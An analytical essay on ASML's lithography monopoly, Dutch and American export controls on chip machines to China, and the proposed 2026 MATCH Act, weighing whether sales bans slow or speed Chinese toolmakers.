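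Hijink reports that ASML's answer is that nobody can build a working machine from isolated pieces of knowledge. This is reasonable for stolen documents but less reassuring about engineers, who know how the pieces fit together. Former ASML engineers built the Chinese EUV prototype that Reuters described.

### A broken agreement?

Baazil and Koc's 2025 book describes a company that is less open with governments. It alleges that ASML broke a gentlemen's agreement with Washington about sales to China and made the Americans an unusual offer. ASML rejects any suggestion that it offered to act on a government's behalf, which gives an idea of what the alleged offer was. ASML says it warned Baazil and Koc in writing before publication, and it reserved the right to take further action.

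ASML denies that it "would or did consciously and willingly break" an agreement with any government. That wording leaves room for a misunderstanding. A gentlemen's agreement is unwritten, so American officials could have believed that ASML had promised restraint while ASML believed it had promised only to obey the law. The sales figures explain why American officials might have felt cheated, but they can't show that anyone made a promise.

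The alleged offer is harder to reconcile with Hijink's portrait of a company that wants to supply everyone equally. Such a company would put its business with Chinese customers at great risk if it secretly worked for Washington. Baazil and Koc's anonymous sources may have told them things that ASML would not tell a visitor like Hijink. The public evidence isn't enough to tell which account is closer to the truth.

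### Parts for a military institute

In December 2025 the Dutch television programme Nieuwsuur reported that ASML had supplied customers linked to the Chinese military. According to Techzine's summary, one part for a chip machine went to an institute in Chongqing in 2024. The institute belongs to the state defence group CETC and says in its brochures that it houses China's only national laboratory for military chips. ASML also delivered a complete DUV machine to a quantum research academy in Shenzhen in February 2024. The academy works on quantum sensing, which could help to detect submarines. Nieuwsuur could not establish the type of DUV machine or whether it needed a licence.

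ASML would not discuss its customers. In written replies that NOS (2025) published, the company described the items on Nieuwsuur's list as older, generic parts that need no licence. It also said a supplier cannot judge which Chinese chipmakers should be subject to controls.

In Bits&Chips, Van der Lugt attacked the programme because it quoted four anonymous experts who called the parts crucial, but didn't say which parts ASML had delivered or for which machines. Van der Lugt also argued that quantum sensors use old chip technology, that customers can often buy such parts second-hand, and that the Dutch government lacks the staff to check every component. The complaint about missing detail is fair, although ASML had seen the list and could have identified the parts itself. The other points are reasons a ban on parts might not work, but not reasons for ASML to supply a military laboratory.

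EU rules require exporters to report suspected military use of unlisted goods if the destination is under an arms embargo. But the EU's embargo on China is only a political declaration from 1989, and the Dutch foreign ministry told NOS that it doesn't count. This gap in the law allows a Dutch company to send an unlisted part to a Chinese military customer without telling anyone, unless the company has reason to suspect a link to weapons of mass destruction. The ministry says companies often report such cases anyway. It can also demand a licence for a particular shipment, but it won't say how often it has.

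Nieuwsuur also asked ASML whether it felt responsible for deliveries that could strengthen China's armed forces. ASML replied that the Dutch government decides what the company may export. The ministry had told Nieuwsuur a month earlier that deliveries to China's defence industry were undesirable.

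## Is ASML a chokepoint, and who controls it?

A supplier is a chokepoint if its customers have no substitute, a rival would need many years to copy the product, and somebody can cut off the supply. Even a monopolist has little to withhold if its customers already own all the machines they need.

At the launch of *Focus*, Hijink contrasted ASML's role as a utility with the American view of its machines as a weapon. The two descriptions are compatible, because withholding a product that everyone needs does harm. In a podcast interview, Yu's *Marc Hijink Discusses ASML, EUV, and the Geopolitical Competition* (2025), he compared ASML to the "oven of the bakery". That comparison is more accurate than the utility in one respect, because a power company can cut off its customers immediately, while machines ASML has already sold keep working after it stops taking orders.

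### EUV and immersion DUV

EUV meets all three conditions. Only ASML sells the machines, and the Dutch licence requirement has kept them out of China. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) is the most detailed public forecast of how long copying them would take, and it uses ASML's own history as a guide. ASML shipped its first EUV tools in 2006, and Low, Turner and Dean date the start of commercial chip production with EUV to 2019. Each machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers. Low, Turner and Dean expect Chinese EUV machines to reach large-scale commercial use in the late 2030s.

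Hijink told Yu in March 2025 that China would need 10 to 15 years to catch up, which gives nearly the same dates. But ASML's chief executive gave the same range in 2024, so Hijink's estimate may not be independent. He also gives much of the credit to ASML's corporate culture, which he thinks others would struggle to copy. That may be true, but it is much harder to check than the number of suppliers.

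A forecast based on one company's history is fragile, as Low and colleagues acknowledge. Chinese engineers know which technical route worked, and they have state support. But ASML could buy from the best suppliers in the world, while China has to develop many of its own.

Low and colleagues put ASML's share of the immersion DUV market at 98.7 per cent and expect Chinese machines to reach large-scale use in the mid 2030s, so ASML's DUV machines are also hard to replace and slow to copy. Cutting China off from them is harder, because Chinese factories already have several hundred. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the memory-chip makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. It also estimates that without ASML's maintenance, Chinese factories would produce more faulty chips within 12 to 18 months. Servicing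 is therefore the part of the DUV business that could still be used as a chokepoint.

China's dependence on imported lithography machines limits both how many AI chips it can make and how good they are. Its most advanced production, at seven nanometres, uses immersion DUV machines. Low and colleagues argue that until China can build its own, it can expand that production only with imports that the Dutch government controls. Without EUV, it can't effectively make chips more advanced than seven nanometres, while TSMC already makes them at two. In their view, China could make many more AI chips if it built its own immersion machines, and better ones if it also built EUV machines.

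### Where American power comes from

ASML bought the American lithography firm Silicon Valley Group (SVG) in 2001, only after a US national-security review, and Cymer, a San Diego maker of light sources, in 2013. Owning Cymer protected ASML's supply of light sources from competitors but not from the US government, because anything shipped from Cymer's California factory to Veldhoven is still an American export.

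The 25 per cent threshold for American parts, which reportedly kept the Trump administration from blocking SMIC's EUV machine directly, still applied to ASML until 2023. At the $150 million that Reuters gave as the machine's price, it came to $37.5 million. If the American parts were worth $30 million, their share would be 20 per cent, and the machine would need only a Dutch licence. If they were worth $40 million, the share would be about 27 per cent, and ASML would need an American licence too. (The values of the parts are invented.)

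In October 2023 the US lowered its threshold for American content to zero for ASML and two Japanese companies, as Innovation Origins reported. A single American component was enough for the US to restrict a machine's export. The Biden administration used this power narrowly at first. Its restriction on the NXT:1980i covered only a limited number of Chinese factories making advanced chips, and others could still order the machine.

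Another American rule, the foreign direct product rule, can cover goods made abroad with American software or technology. ASML could therefore replace every American part in its machines and still be subject to US law.

A sale needs the approval of both the US and Dutch governments, so either can block it. ASML's preferences matter only once both have agreed. Germany could in principle have similar influence, because Zeiss makes the mirrors for ASML's machines there.

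### Premium or coercion?

The panel at the Eindhoven launch in November 2023 argued about whether Europe could do anything about US pressure on ASML. Joris Teer thought it had little choice, because European countries can't defend themselves against Russia without American troops. People sometimes say Europe hasn't paid the premium for this insurance. According to Innovation Origins, Teer replied that ASML had become the premium: "this is how we pay the Americans for their military power". He expected Europe to need the US for another 10 to 15 years.

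Some later events support Teer. The Dutch government extended its DUV rule in September 2024, bringing it closer to Washington's. But an insurance premium normally buys agreed cover at an agreed price, whereas each Dutch concession led to a new demand. The US also didn't need to use its troops as leverage in October 2023, because the zero threshold allowed it to act without Dutch consent. Firm evidence that American negotiators linked chip machines to defence would help Teer's case more than Van der Lugt's unsourced claim about Ukraine does.

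Teer also suggested that Europe could use ASML's dominance to its own advantage, for instance by supplying the newest machine to TSMC instead of Intel. He said the Americans couldn't stop this. That seems too confident, because ASML needs American parts to build the machine.

Van der Lugt, who was on the same panel, thought the EU could respond because the American measures now restricted trade, which the EU handles, whereas national security is left to each member state. It could use its anti-coercion instrument, a law against countries that use economic pressure to force a decision on a member state. The instrument is meant to deter such pressure and help the EU negotiate an end to it. If that fails, the EU can impose countermeasures, including tariffs. Van der Lugt said the EU had adopted the instrument in 2018, but only the idea dates from then, and the law was not yet in force when the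 panel met.

Liesje Schreinemacher, the Dutch trade minister at the time, did not think the instrument applied. She thought the American restrictions were not directed against the Netherlands and did not amount to coercion of a member state. Frans-Paul van der Putten, an independent analyst of China and geopolitics, told Innovation Origins that this was wrong, because the US was now deciding which machines the Netherlands could export. He said the EU should change the instrument if it didn't cover such a case.

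Using the instrument looked harder politically than legally. Clara van de Wiel, an EU correspondent on the panel, said Brussels wasn't ready to use it. Tobias Gehrke of the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Innovation Origins that the Dutch had already tried to start a European debate about ASML in Berlin and Paris but found little interest. France wanted exports to remain a national matter. Gehrke also thought the US was too important an ally for such a step.

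Van der Lugt's legal argument is stronger now than it was in 2023, when Schreinemacher could describe the American rules as aimed at China and merely affecting the Netherlands. The MATCH Act would give allied governments a deadline to change their own policy and would impose American controls if they didn't, which is much closer to what the instrument was designed for.

### The MATCH Act

Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, announced the MATCH Act on 2 April 2026. Their press release, *Senators Kim and Ricketts Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Andy Kim, 2026), uses "chokepoint" to mean equipment that adversaries cannot build themselves, such as immersion DUV equipment. This definition leaves out whether anyone can cut off the supply, but the rest of the bill is meant to ensure that Washington can.

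As introduced, the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would end sales and servicing of chokepoint equipment throughout China, except at existing foreign-owned factories. It would impose wider restrictions on every factory run by SMIC, Huawei, CXMT, YMTC and the chipmaker Hua Hong. The restrictions there would cover foreign products with any American content. They would also cover products containing chips presumably designed or made with American technology, which must include almost anything with electronics.

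The US would first have to try diplomacy. The Commerce and State Departments would have 150 days after the bill became law to certify either that an ally had adopted equivalent controls or that talks had failed. If talks had failed, Commerce would have to apply American controls to that country's machines. The departments could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the ally was taking concrete steps. If Trump signed the bill at the end of December 2026, the Dutch would have until the end of May 2027, or late August with the extension.

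The bill's sponsors make a security argument and a commercial one. Ricketts says Chinese buyers use front companies to get around restrictions on particular firms, which is a good reason for a countrywide rule. He also complains that American toolmakers face stricter limits than their foreign competitors, which he says "puts American companies last". Dutch politicians may conclude that the bill is partly about market share. But it does answer one of Van der Lugt's complaints, because the countrywide ban would also cover equipment made in the US. The press release lists a type of etching tool alongside immersion DUV.

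The bill also refers to "positive incentives" for allies but doesn't specify any. This gap is conspicuous because Hijink said in 2024 that the Dutch would need something in return for giving up sales to China.

The Dutch foreign ministry rejected the bill in November. A spokesperson told Politico that measures reaching beyond US borders were "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The government prefers to judge licences case by case, IO+ reports. On 26 November Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the restrictions went "far, far too far". But the government was also preparing for the bill to pass (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

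This refusal is much more open than the one in 2019, when the government let SMIC's licence expire without explanation. The Dutch parliament has since written to Congress to warn that the bill could undermine the technological lead it is meant to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten, beside President Macron in Paris, called the restrictions "extremely unwise".

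France can offer its support without wanting the EU to run export policy, because a government that regards exports as a national matter has its own reasons to object when Washington tries to decide them. The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said allies should agree on export controls through discussion (葉, 2026, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*). German backing is less clear. IO+ mentions criticism from Bernd Lange, a German member of the European Parliament, but not from the German government. In their reported remarks, Sjoerdsma, Jetten and Šefčovič criticised the bill but did not threaten to use the anti-coercion instrument.

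The White House told European officials who raised the matter that the bill was Congress's initiative, according to a senior European official cited in 葉's summary of foreign press reports. That answer lets the White House leave the blame to Congress. It also means the Dutch have to persuade legislators, who don't depend on Dutch cooperation the way diplomats and generals do.

In July 2026 members of Congress moved to add the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips to the annual defence bill. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Support grew in the autumn because of press reports about a suspected Chinese spying case that involved Nvidia and had little to do with ASML.

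On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the three bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed. As of 5 December, Congress had not held its final vote, which was due before the holiday recess.

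Negotiators have softened the terms on servicing. ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China but would not face an outright ban, Faisal reports. The April text also required a licence, with a policy of refusing applications, so how much the new terms help depends on how the Commerce Department treats applications. Either way, Washington would gain a formal say over repairs to Dutch machines. ASML could also get into trouble in China, where blocking rules allow Beijing to forbid companies from complying with foreign sanctions.

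### Do bans speed China up?

ASML's main argument against the bill is that it would backfire, because limits on sales would make Chinese rivals build their own tools faster. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said this in October 2026, according to Stanciuc. Hijink had reported the same argument from inside ASML in a 2024 profile for WIRED. ASML benefits if people believe the argument, but the argument could still be right.

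A ban on ASML's sales to China could plausibly help Chinese toolmakers by giving them the customers they need. A new lithography machine becomes reliable only after years of use in a real factory, and a chipmaker that can buy from ASML has little reason to put up with a worse Chinese machine. However, the Chinese government wants Chinese-made machines whether or not ASML can sell there, and the bill's sponsors also want to stop Chinese toolmakers from buying components from the US and its allies.

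China has recently made real but small progress on immersion DUV. In July 2026 Shanghai Aishengna delivered its first five machines, and Chinese factories began testing them for 28-nanometre chips, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, describes this as a move towards limited commercial use. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, compares China's five machines a year with ASML's 130. The five machines on trial are far from meeting the Senate bill's standard for when a Chinese tool has caught up, which is that chipmakers outside China would be as willing to use it as the market leader's.

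The newest evidence on EUV is a light source that the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex exhibited in October 2026. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports the company's claim that 90 per cent of it is Chinese. The company's website lists a low-power model with an output of just over 15 watts, a 1,000-watt laser and more than 100 hours of continuous operation. These are the company's own figures, and EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026) could not confirm that this was the model on display. ASML's light source already produced 100 watts at an earlier stage described in Hijink's book. Exhibition staff thought mass production of the Langdao light source alone was three to five years away.

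None of this shows whether the controls accelerated Chinese work, since nobody knows how fast it would have gone without them. Some forecasters are more optimistic about China than Low and colleagues. In March 2026, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis predicted that China would have fully domestic DUV tools and "pre-commercial" EUV tools by 2030. The disagreement about EUV may be smaller than it looks, because ASML's EUV machines were arguably pre-commercial for thirteen years.

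There is a strong case that a ban on EUV sales delays China, because China has no stock of EUV machines to use while it catches up. For immersion DUV, the effect depends on how long China's stocks last and how much a ban speeds up its development of its own machines. Suppose a sales ban starts in 2027, existing stocks last until 2030, and Chinese machines would otherwise be ready for large-scale use in 2036. If the ban brings that date forward by two years, China is short of new machines from 2030 to 2034. If it brings the date forward by six years, there is no shortage, and the ban only reduces ASML's sales. The three-year stockpile is an estimate for two memory-chip makers, so other Chinese firms might run short sooner. A ban on servicing would hurt them sooner still, because it would also affect the machines they already have.
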